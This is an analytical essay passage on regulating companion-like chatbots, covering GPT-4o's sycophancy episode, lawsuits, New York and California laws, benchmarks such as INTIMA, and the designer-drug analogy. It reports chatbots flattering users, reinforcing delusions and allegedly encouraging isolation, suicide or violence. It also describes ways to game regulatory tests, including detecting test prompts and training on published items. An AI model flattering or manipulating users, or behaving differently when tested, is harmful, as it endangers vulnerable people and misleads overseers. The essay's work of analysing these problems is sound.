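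Pataranutaporn and colleagues give the best-known evidence that people find AI partners by accident. They used an AI model to label the 1,506 top-ranked posts in the Reddit community from December 2024 to August 2025. In 10.2% of posts, the relationship had grown unintentionally out of practical use, while in 6.5% the user had deliberately looked for a companion. Most posts were in neither group. Of the posts in either group, about 61% described an unintended relationship.

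That is weak evidence for a general rate, because the researchers counted popular posts rather than members, and a story of unexpected love may attract more votes than one about a relationship someone set out to find. When they repeated the labelling with a second model, its labels agreed only moderately with the first model's. ChatGPT and other OpenAI systems appeared as partners in 36.7% of posts, against 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika, an app sold as a companion. But Replika's users have their own forum, so they may have posted there instead. The study still shows that a general-purpose chatbot can become a partner for people who started using it for work.

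A forum's size isn't a good measure of how many people have relationships with bots. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) analysed 5,504 posts from eight AI companion communities and found that only 45% were about the writer's own relationship with a bot, even though the search terms favoured posts about relationships and attachment.

A small share of users can still be many people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or around 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The company has since stressed how ordinary most use is. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's figures for teenagers: nearly nine in ten use ChatGPT for learning, information, building skills or productivity, and they spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. Both of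 these figures could be right even if a few teenagers talk to ChatGPT for hours every night and some of them also use it for homework.

### What OpenAI knew about GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the main model behind ChatGPT for about a year. Its history is unusually well documented, mostly because OpenAI published its own findings.

| Date | What OpenAI had found or heard | What it did |
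|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Some testers spoke to the model as if they shared a bond with it | Published this and promised further study |
| October–November 2024 | Classifiers picked up pet names and signs of dependence in real conversations | Published the research with MIT in 2025 |
| April 2025 | Some expert testers thought an update felt slightly off | Released the update, then withdrew it |
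| August 2025 | Users protested when GPT-4o disappeared | Restored it for paying customers |
| October 2025 | About 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened attachment | Added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests |
| February 2026 | About 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day | Retired it from ChatGPT |

An update on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o so flattering that users posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and supporting decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It later explained that it had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and that this weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. ChatGPT's memory feature sometimes made the problem worse.

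Before release, a few expert testers noticed that the model's manner was off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and people who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with those people and later called this the wrong decision. The flattery was a side effect, but of a signal that OpenAI had chosen, and against the advice of some of its testers. OpenAI also wrote that it had come to recognise how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, so after May 2025 it could hardly claim not to know about this use.

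Users' attachment to GPT-4o became obvious in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT. Many complained that the replacement was cold. A member of the community that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied wrote that losing access to one AI partner for a week felt "like my heart was ripped from my chest". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and soon made GPT-5 warmer. Sam Altman wrote that the company had been closely tracking people's attachment to particular models "for the past year or so".

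Some people wanted the old model back for other reasons, such as having built it into their work or preferring it for creative writing. When OpenAI announced the final retirement in January 2026, it said it had restored the model partly because users liked its conversational style and warmth. So by August 2025 the company knew that some users were attached to GPT-4o and that warmth was part of the attraction, and it put the model back on sale. Restoring the model is stronger evidence of a choice than the April update, which OpenAI withdrew.

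### What plaintiffs mean by "design"

Families and state governments have sued over harm from chatbots. McQue counted at least 75 such lawsuits by September 2026. In several cases about general-purpose models, the user began with ordinary tasks. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes the complaint over Zane Shamblin, 23, who started using ChatGPT for homework. His family alleges that after the upgrade to GPT-4o, ChatGPT encouraged him to isolate himself, and that this contributed to his suicide.

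In the best-known case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, sixteen-year-old Adam Raine also began by using ChatGPT for schoolwork. He later confided suicidal thoughts to it, and it offered to help write a suicide note. He died in April 2025. His parents allege that OpenAI deliberately chose features that foster dependence, including memory, a human-like manner and constant agreement. Raine died two weeks before the flattering update, so their claim concerns the ordinary version of GPT-4o, and withdrawing the update doesn't address it.

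Jacob Irwin's lawyers make the same argument in Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025). Irwin came to believe in a theory of faster-than-light travel and spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals. The lawyers call this "not a glitch or an unforeseen edge case" and blame OpenAI's design choices.

OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In the court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. If those facts are right, they count against the claim that the chatbot caused his death, but they don't settle whether its manner was a design choice. A lonely teenager may still prefer talking to a chatbot that repeatedly refers him to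 a helpline.

The family of Jonathan Gavalas, who died at 36 in October 2025, sued Google in March 2026. They allege that he formed a relationship with Gemini, that Google designed it to stay in character and keep users emotionally engaged, and that it encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* replies that Gemini "is designed to not encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm" and that "AI models are not perfect". Google added that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline. In effect, Google is claiming that the product departed from its design, but it doesn't say whether staying in character for weeks was also a departure. Google had not yet filed an answer in court by April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*.

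States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, alleging that the company built ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" to increase engagement and subscriptions (Shanley, *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*). Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

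Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. The states cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users and builds dependency. They could therefore win on the safety claims without a court deciding whether OpenAI meant ChatGPT to be a companion.

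Courts have so far ruled only on preliminary questions. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a case against Character.AI and Google to proceed, including claims that the app's design was defective. Bloomberg Government's *Google, chatbot maker to face bulk of suit over teen suicide* (2025) described what counts as a design defect in a consumer AI product as a novel question. The companies settled before a trial could answer it, and the app was a companion product, not a general-purpose one. The cases about general-purpose products are at an earlier stage. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) groups *Raine* with other suits against OpenAI, twelve in all according to the National Law Review. In a federal case over a murder and suicide, Judge Seeborg refused to put the case on hold for the California suits, but did not rule on the merits.

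Even a clear win for the plaintiffs might not help a regulator who has to apply a purpose test. In product liability law, "design" means how the maker configured the product. A California jury can find a design defective because the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or because its risks outweigh its benefits. The plaintiffs before Seeborg use the first test, arguing in a passage quoted by the Daily Journal that no reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to "validate a user's paranoid delusions". The plaintiffs don't have to show that OpenAI wanted this. New York's 2025 chatbot law, however, covers a system "designed to simulate" a relationship, which on the narrower reading refers to the maker's aim.

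### Does a known side effect become a design?

Plaintiffs and regulators can connect the two meanings by conceding that companion-like behaviour first appeared by accident, but arguing that it was no longer accidental once the developer had measured it, could have removed it, and released the next version with it.

This argument is somewhat persuasive for software, because developers replace their models every few months and decide each time what to change. Anthropic reports that training keeps romantic roleplay below 0.1% of Claude's conversations. If that explanation is right, developers can train models to do this less. The rate may also be low because people who want a romantic partner choose other products, but it still weakens the excuse that the behaviour comes with the technology.

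The argument is still flawed because knowing that a result will follow is different from aiming at it. A dentist knows that drilling will hurt but doesn't drill in order to cause pain. American criminal law also separates purpose from knowledge, and the FDA won't infer a new intended use just because a drug's maker knows how doctors prescribe it. To test for purpose, we can ask whether the developer would have kept the behaviour if it did nothing to attach users to the product. The dentist would gladly use a painless drill. Similarly, a developer that keeps a warm tone because it helps people understand explanations could claim that it would keep the tone even if users didn't become attached.

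OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o is a harder case for the company, which brought the model back partly because users missed its warmth. But this proves at most that OpenAI meant to supply a warm conversational style. New York's definition refers to a sustained relationship, and a lawyer would need more evidence to show that OpenAI aimed to provide one.

That evidence is inside the companies, and officials have begun to ask for it. In June 2026 New York's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI on behalf of a group of 42 states. Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that the subpoena demands records on sycophancy and on how the company keeps users engaged. The claim that companion-like behaviour was "not designed" will be difficult to defend if the records show staff celebrating longer nightly conversations among lonely users, but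 it will look fairer if they show staff trying and failing to reduce dependence.

Treating measurement as proof of design would also punish companies for studying their products. OpenAI voluntarily studied dependence and published the results with MIT. If publishing made ChatGPT a companion under the law, other developers' lawyers would advise against similar research. A legislature can avoid this by requiring every operator to study how its product affects users. The July 2026 version of California's SB 1119 required operators to assess risks to children using, among other things, "empirical data from actual use". Under such a duty, no company would gain by staying ignorant, but the law couldn't use knowledge of these effects to distinguish companions from other chatbots, because every company would have it.

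Making a product's status depend on what its maker has learned also creates a practical problem, because the same model can become a companion without any change to its code. If the developer had studied its users and an operator licensing the model had not, the developer's product would be a companion and the operator's identical product would not. Courts routinely consider what a company knew when they assign blame after an injury. But knowledge is a poor test of which products a law covers, because an operator needs to know before launch whether it must have a crisis protocol.

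Drafters can also avoid disputes over a developer's motives. The July version of SB 1119 defined a sycophantic reply as one that validates a user's preferences "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". The words "or effect" would let an official rely on what the replies did, though someone would have to measure that effect.

When a statute's definition depends on the developer's purpose, how the developer responds to companion-like use is better evidence of that purpose than the fact that it noticed the use. Suppose the company behind the office assistant finds that one customer in five hundred confides in the assistant most nights. If the company adds a crisis-line message and changes nothing else, it has responded to a side effect. If its product team sees that these customers almost never cancel and adds a bedtime check-in about how they are feeling, the company has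 started designing a companion, even if its website describes the product as a productivity tool.

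## Can companion-like behaviour be measured well enough to enforce a law?

Under a behaviour test, officials don't have to argue about what a developer intended, but someone has to establish what the chatbot does. British forensic scientists face a similar task when they show that a powder can affect the mind. Their task is easier in one respect, because a sealed packet contains the same substance at the trial as it did at the arrest, whereas a chatbot may answer the same message differently a minute later.

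### Why a single conversation proves little

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. If a model calls the user "my dear" in 2% of its replies to a certain message, a tester who sends that message once has a 2% chance of seeing the phrase. Sending it a hundred times raises the chance to 87%.

Replies also depend on the user's earlier conversations. When the divorced customer opens the office assistant, the software gives the model notes from months of them. A tester's new account has no notes, so the tester is in effect examining a different product.

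Heavy users run more risk than a short test suggests. If each reply has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a forbidden statement, a conversation of ten replies has about a 1 in 10,000 chance. Someone who receives 300 replies a night for a year gets 109,500 replies and has about a two in three chance of seeing at least one forbidden statement. The real risk may be higher, because a model tends to continue in the tone a conversation has taken.

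Developers also keep changing the product. A regulator who tested ChatGPT in March or June 2025 would have missed the short-lived April update that made GPT-4o more flattering.

### What the benchmarks measure

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) presents a benchmark (a standard set of tests) for companion-like behaviour. The researchers, who work at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, started with 698 posts from a ChatGPT forum that contained the word "companion" and chose 53 detailed personal accounts. From these they listed things users do, such as naming the chatbot, saying they love it or using it in place of a therapist. Three AI models then each wrote four test messages for each of 31 of these behaviours. The researchers discarded four poor messages, leaving 368.

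They sent each message once to four models and had a fifth model, Qwen-3, rate the replies as low, medium or high on a list of traits. Some traits encourage companionship: excessive agreement, human-like talk, prolonging the conversation, and presenting the AI as better than people. Others set boundaries, such as referring the user to a friend or a professional. All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least.

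The other two models had different weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely of the four to resist being treated as a person when users spoke of love or friendship, but it set fewer boundaries than OpenAI's o3-mini when users described loneliness or distress. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that models set fewer boundaries when users are most vulnerable, but this describes Claude better than o3-mini. A single overall score would hide the difference, so a regulator would need separate scores for separate situations.

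INTIMA also leaves out much of what the laws cover. Every test is one message and one reply, with no memory, so INTIMA can't detect a breach of New York's ban on using personal information that a child disclosed more than twelve hours earlier. Longer replies were also more likely to show any given trait, so a developer might improve its score just by shortening the chatbot's replies.

*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies INTIMA's ratings to conversations in which a persona makes a series of personal disclosures, which is closer to how people use a companion. But the judges still see one disclosure and one reply at a time, so they could miss dependence that builds over many ordinary-looking exchanges.

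Tests of sycophancy need something to compare the model's answer with. If a question has a right answer, a researcher can object to the model's correct reply and see whether the model changes it. Personal advice has no right answer to check against, so the Stanford study used ordinary people's answers as the baseline and found that AI answers endorsed bad behaviour 49% more often. If people endorsed such behaviour in 40% of their answers, for example, the AI figure would be about 60%. A legislature would still have to decide how far above the human rate is too far.

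According to the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the same study found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and more convinced that they were right. This finding is valuable to legislators because it is evidence of harm as well as style, but a regulator could hardly repeat the experiment for every update of every chatbot.

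### Do the judges agree?

An AI judge costs little to run and applies the same instructions to every reply, but Kaffee and colleagues warn that its ratings depend on its biases. *Beyond Small Talk* used three AI judges and took the most common rating. The three judges each gave a different rating in only about 1.57% of judgments.

All three judges differed in only 1.57% of cases, but this doesn't show that they agree about the few replies that could break a law. The rate is far below the 22% expected if they chose at random among "low", "medium" and "high". But if each judge chose "low" 90% of the time and otherwise split evenly between "medium" and "high", without reading the replies, all three would differ in just 6 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1.35%, of cases.

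A court would care more about whether human readers agree than whether AI judges do. In INTIMA, Gemma-3 answered one declaration of affection by saying "That means so much to me", then added that as an AI it doesn't experience things as humans do. One reader could take this as a claim to have feelings and another as a disclaimer. Agreement between AI judges doesn't show how often human readers would disagree about such a reply, and models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes.

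### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. A million conversations will then contain about 100 breaches. If the company tests 3,000 conversations before release, it has a 74% chance of finding no breaches.

If the true rate of breaches is p, the chance of finding none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. A test of 3,000 conversations that finds no breaches therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, which would still allow up to 1,000 breaches in a million conversations.

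| Conversations tested, all clean | Rate is probably below | Chance of missing a fault that occurs in 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 368 | 1 in 120 | 96% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Almost zero |

These limits hold only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the judge catches every breach. If the judge misses half of the breaches, a test of 3,000 conversations in which it finds none rules out only rates above about 1 in 500. Testers can find breaches faster by writing messages designed to provoke them, but the breach rate on such messages can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

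Checking real conversations raises the opposite problem of false alarms. If a million conversations include 100 breaches, an AI judge that catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 10,100 conversations, of which roughly 10,000 contain no breach. Somebody would have to read the flagged conversations, and many would contain a child's private thoughts.

### New York's "at any point"

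The version of New York's 2026 law printed for the New York State Senate defines unsafe features as design features that generate a listed output "at any point" during an interaction. Read literally, this means the attorney general doesn't have to show how often the output appears, that the company wanted it, or that it hurt anyone, so one authentic transcript could be enough proof.

Officials could produce the transcript themselves. The law protects any user in New York until the operator has determined by an approved method that the user is not a minor. An investigator in New York who opens an account and skips the age check would seem to qualify, and could then ask the chatbot about a poem to see whether it responds with flattery.

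An operator has no equally simple defence. Even if its test of 3,000 conversations finds no breaches, there could still be hundreds in a million. It would need about three million conversations without a breach to show that the rate is probably below one in a million. Companies have little time to prepare, as LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Governor Hochul signed the bill on 28 October, which left them about nine weeks.

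The words "design features" may give operators some protection. A company could argue that one stray compliment among millions of replies is an accident rather than a feature. In response, the attorney general would want to show that the chatbot produces such compliments repeatedly or that a setting encourages them, so measurement would still matter. A court might instead hold that the model itself is the design feature, and then one output would be enough.

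If each of the 100 breaches in the example counted as a violation, at up to $25,000 each, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million per million conversations. The attorney general is unlikely to sue over a single compliment, much as British prosecutors were unlikely to pursue florists under the psychoactive substances law. But the British offence also requires a seller to know, or be reckless about, whether someone is likely to consume the product for its psychoactive effect, and New York's law has no similar requirement for flattery.

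### California's "reasonable measures"

SB 1119 requires much more evidence. A transcript shows that an operator's measures failed once, but a prosecutor also has to show that they were inadequate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill in July, and legislators then amended it further.

Suppose two chatbots each flatter children excessively in 1 of 10,000 conversations. One operator tests every version, reads complaints and corrects faults within a week. The other has seen the excessive flattery in its own reports for six months and not corrected it. A court could find the first operator's measures reasonable and the second's negligent, even though both chatbots flattered children at the same rate.

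| | New York's 2026 law | California's SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| What an official must prove | A design feature generated a listed output at any point | The operator failed to take reasonable measures against listed conduct |
| Most useful evidence | A transcript | Test results, complaints and internal records |
| Does a low failure rate help the operator? | Very little, on a literal reading | Yes |
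| Maximum civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |

SB 1119 requires operators to produce some of this evidence. Their risk assessments must cite the public benchmarks they consulted, and an operator that relied only on public benchmarks must explain why. A company could therefore use INTIMA, but would have to justify using nothing else. The duty to reassess a substantially modified chatbot also addresses part of the updating problem, although the operator initially decides whether a change is substantial.

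The audits come later, and they examine the company's procedures more than the chatbot's behaviour. The law defines an audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, and systems" needed for compliance. The auditor must describe the operator's tests of its safeguards, but the law doesn't require the auditor to run a fresh sample of conversations or set a maximum failure rate. A company with careful procedures could pass even if its chatbot still flattered some children.

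After the first audit, an operator must be audited again every two years and before any substantial modification that increases the risk to children. Operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, and this exemption probably covers most makers of dedicated companion apps. The operator pays the auditor, but can't make payment depend on the result. The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report only for cause.

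Even so, an auditor can examine facts that don't appear in transcripts, such as whether managers ignored a warning from their own testers. The lead auditor also certifies the results under penalty of perjury. Such an audit may be more useful than a benchmark score to an official trying to prove negligence.

### Passing the test without fixing the product

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with a *defeat device*, a mechanism that reduces pollution control in normal driving. Official emissions tests put a car on rollers and ran it through a set pattern of speeds. The car's software recognised the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road it relaxed them, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars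 worldwide had the software.

Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by attaching portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. European regulators later added road tests to their procedure. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017. Its conduct was evasion, because the emissions limits applied to the cars and the company concealed the breach.

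A chatbot operator could do something similar by recognising a regulator's standard messages and sending them to a more cautious model. A developer could also improve its score without deceiving anyone. Hugging Face has published all 368 INTIMA messages, so the developer could train a model to answer them well and leave its behaviour in long conversations unchanged. AI models can also behave differently when tested than in ordinary use, even if nobody has programmed them to.

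Regulators can make this harder by keeping some test messages secret, using ordinary-looking accounts on the live product, and comparing the results with a sample of real conversations. New York's attorney general can already use the live product like any other customer. Real conversations are harder to obtain, because the operator holds them and users expect privacy. California's auditors get access to the documents they reasonably need, but the operator can require them to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict their notes.

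### Is "flattery" too vague to enforce?

New York's law bans outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy" but defines neither word. If a teenager asks whether an essay is good and the chatbot calls it excellent, an official would have to decide whether the praise was deserved. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, told the California committee that an earlier ban on excessive sycophancy was too vague to comply with and could invite censorship. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked legislators to prohibit specific, identifiable conduct instead.

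The drafters of that earlier version tried to be precise by borrowing from California's privacy law, which defines a "dark pattern" as an interface that substantially impairs a user's autonomy or choice. Their definition would have required measuring the flattery's effect on the user. The final wording, which covers flattery "disproportionate to the context", requires only a judgement about the conversation. Benchmarks don't remove the need for judgement, since INTIMA's definition of sycophancy refers to validating emotions "without appropriate nuance".

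Courts tolerate some vagueness. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a village ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court said that laws with civil penalties can be less precise than criminal ones, but a stricter test applies if a law interferes with free speech. The penalties for flattery in both chatbot laws are civil, which helps the states, so the outcome may depend largely on whether courts treat a chatbot's replies as speech.

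California's law looks less open to a vagueness challenge, because an operator that takes reasonable precautions doesn't break it by misjudging one compliment. Similarly, courts upheld the Analogue Act in the drug cases partly because prosecutors had to prove what the seller knew or intended. New York's attorney general can write regulations, and including examples of permitted and forbidden praise would give operators fairer notice, but would also show them what to design around.

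xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has already made the vagueness argument against another AI law, Colorado's AI Act. It called the act "unconstitutionally vague" because key terms are undefined, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, and also argued that the act would force Grok to promote the state's views. The act concerns discrimination by AI systems, so even a ruling for xAI wouldn't decide whether "flattery" is clear enough.

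### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

FIRE, an American free-speech group, objected to a different New York chatbot bill, arguing that the First Amendment protects chatbot speech, like other expression, from officials who think it misleading or harmful. Companies have made related arguments in injury lawsuits. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred every private injury claim against it because the claims challenged expressive speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Users also have a right to receive information, which wouldn't depend on whether the software has any rights.

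The California committee's staff reply that a chatbot generates text one token at a time rather than delivering a message a person chose in advance. They quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein: "If AI is operating on its own, it can be stopped". They also rely on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as an AI system makes more of the choices. But the majority in that case treated social media companies' editorial decisions as generally protected even when algorithms carry them out.

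The staff's argument is weaker when a company carefully shapes what its chatbot says. The staff acknowledge the view of Eugene Volokh and other scholars that a model's output may express the ideas of people who crafted it to reflect their own views. A company has a stronger free speech claim if it says it deliberately gave the chatbot a warm personality, but saying so is also evidence that it designed a companion. Calling the warmth an accident avoids that admission but weakens the company's claim to be expressing anything.

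No court appears to have ruled on a companion-chatbot statute by early December 2026. The closest decision about a chatbot is the May 2025 ruling that let the Florida case against Character.AI proceed. The judge was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech, and so rejected the company's free-speech defence at that stage. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the point. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting has asked a federal court to reject a similar defence by OpenAI.

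Courts have ruled both ways on laws about social media features. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against designs and features that platforms know can cause harm, finding that it probably prohibited too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law, *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech*, 2025). In August 2026 a California judge refused to block a law on addictive feeds, reasoning that a personalised feed for a minor is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not speech (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). A state could make the same argument about a chatbot's flattering replies, although a chatbot writes its own sentences, which look more like speech than a feed's arrangement of other people's posts.

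The users' age helps the states defend these laws, up to a point. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with a large amount of sexual material. That ruling supports New York's ban on sexual content for minors more than its ban on offering personal opinions. In 2011 the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, holding that minors have free-speech rights too. Under New York's law, adults who decline the age check also lose access to the restricted features.

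Governor Hochul has shown some concern about these limits. On 20 November, about three weeks after signing the chatbot law, she vetoed a bill requiring every generative AI system to warn users that its answers may be inaccurate. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) quotes her objection to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that would reach artistic work. The chatbot law also covers nearly every generative AI system that holds a conversation, but its restrictions apply only when the user is a minor or the operator hasn't checked the user's age.

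A legal challenge could come quickly. NetChoice, the trade group that won the Arkansas ruling, sued New York on 13 November over a different law, which requires warning messages on social media (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). OpenAI is an unusual supporter of California's law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*), but another company could still sue. Under both chatbot laws, if a court strikes down one part, the rest remains in force, so an operator that defeated the ban on flattery would still have to keep its chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm.

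## How far does the comparison with designer drugs hold?

Comparing chatbot laws with drug laws can mean that chatbots harm people the way drugs do, or only that drafters in the two fields face similar problems. The history of designer drugs is evidence only about the drafting problems, but the two meanings are easy to confuse.

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* reviews 55 comparisons for AI, including toxins, steroids and nuclear weapons, but not designer drugs. The review argues that a comparison can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. It can still mislead by hiding other comparisons, missing a key trait, or suggesting a trait the technology doesn't have. In one experiment the review cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order responses more than those who read about it as a "virus", though most people in both groups favoured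 them. Calling a chatbot a drug could similarly make a ban seem natural before anyone has asked whether it would help.

### What carries over

Drugs are easy to redesign to avoid a ban, and chatbots are probably even easier. A chemist has to make a new molecule, while an operator can stop a chatbot from asking unprompted questions about feelings by editing a few lines of instructions. But redesign is less likely to make a chatbot more dangerous. Some substitutes for banned cannabinoids were far stronger than the originals, whereas removing one behaviour from a chatbot usually leaves its other behaviour much the same.

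Drug sellers copied phrases from the Analogue Act onto their labels, and Nvidia designed chips to fit just under published limits. Large AI companies also have lawyers who read bills closely. The comparison is weaker for the smallest operators. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Noé Campo, who built the companion app Seewa AI alone in three weeks. The site promised users their conversations were encrypted, but Campo could read all of them. A developer like this probably isn't designing around a statute, so a better definition wouldn't make much difference.

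In both fields, legislators are slower than makers, and a capability test needs a list of exceptions. Those exceptions are harder to write for chatbots. Parliament could exempt coffee and ban synthetic cannabis because they are different products, but the same general-purpose assistant can explain fractions and comfort a lonely teenager in one conversation. British courts could tell whether nitrous oxide was for catering or recreation by looking at each sale, whereas an AI company sells the same subscription to everyone.

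Most uses of an assistant are also lawful and useful. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that most children say they use chatbots for homework help and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious. Drug legislators responded to avoidance by widening their definitions, and few people missed the products they banned. An equally wide chatbot ban would take away a homework tool, so, unlike with drugs, a wider definition has to come with lighter duties.

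### A product that its maker can still change

A chatbot usually runs on the operator's computers, so the operator can change it for every user at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. A regulator that finds a fault can therefore demand a repair that reaches existing users, whereas a drug agency cannot alter powder that people have already bought. This partly makes up for slow legislation.

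Repairs can also hurt people. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 changes that companies made to AI companions between February 2023 and May 2026, half of them for safety or regulatory reasons. For 19 of the changes, it analyses about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before and 14 days after each change. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after a change. Several measures worsened more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations.

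The sample leans towards upsetting changes, because the researchers left out changes without documented complaints unless users lost the companion entirely. They also measured the language of whole forums, which can shift when different people start posting. Still, a regulator that orders a change has good reason to require notice and a way to save old conversations.

A downloaded model is much more like a molecule. The file stays the same whatever its developer later decides, and there may be no operator who could be ordered to repair it.

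### Companies with names and assets

Many of the chemists behind designer drugs worked abroad and anonymously, but a state that wants to sue OpenAI or Google knows where to find them. Large AI developers are much like Britain's head shops, most of which stopped selling the drugs when the law left no redesigned version they could sell at a profit. The history of designer drugs therefore gives more reason for optimism about regulating these companies than the chemists' success at evading the law would suggest.

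But a well-known company may not be able to pay. Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it had more than $50 million in debt, which it blamed on development costs, and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney. At New York's maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation, 800 violations would equal that bid.

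Small developers are easier to find than drug chemists, but fining them is less useful. Four spoke to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism under their own names, from France, Canada, Britain and Romania. Campo's app earned about $100 a month. An American attorney general could quickly identify its owner but would gain little from suing in Paris.

### Civil penalties and protected speech

Some Analogue Act cases failed because prosecutors couldn't prove what a seller knew. The main American chatbot laws carry civil penalties, so courts accept less precise wording, and a state usually has to show only that a breach is more likely than not. The difficulty of proving knowledge in those drug cases is therefore a fairly weak argument against defining chatbots by their behaviour.

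Free speech protections have the opposite effect. Selling a drug isn't speech, so legislators could widen a drug definition without raising a free speech problem. Widening a chatbot definition to stop developers from avoiding it also covers more lawful conversation, which gives judges a stronger reason to block the law. In July 2026 xAI brought a First Amendment challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes people in pictures appear undressed. The technology blog Techdirt has no sympathy for such apps but called the law "ridiculously overbroad". A judge ruled against xAI in September because the company had taken almost three months to sue, according to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026). That ruling doesn't settle whether the ban is too broad.

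Courts also disagree about how far protecting children justifies such laws. In June 2026 a federal judge blocked the age-check and parental-consent rules in a Nebraska social media law, but left in place a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's messages (MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026)). At about the same time, a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media, according to Techdirt, which criticised the ruling.

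### Where do restricted users go?

After Britain banned drugs based on their effects, street dealers took over some of the trade. The equivalent for chatbots would be users switching to products with fewer safeguards. Some people clearly do this, but there is little evidence of how many.

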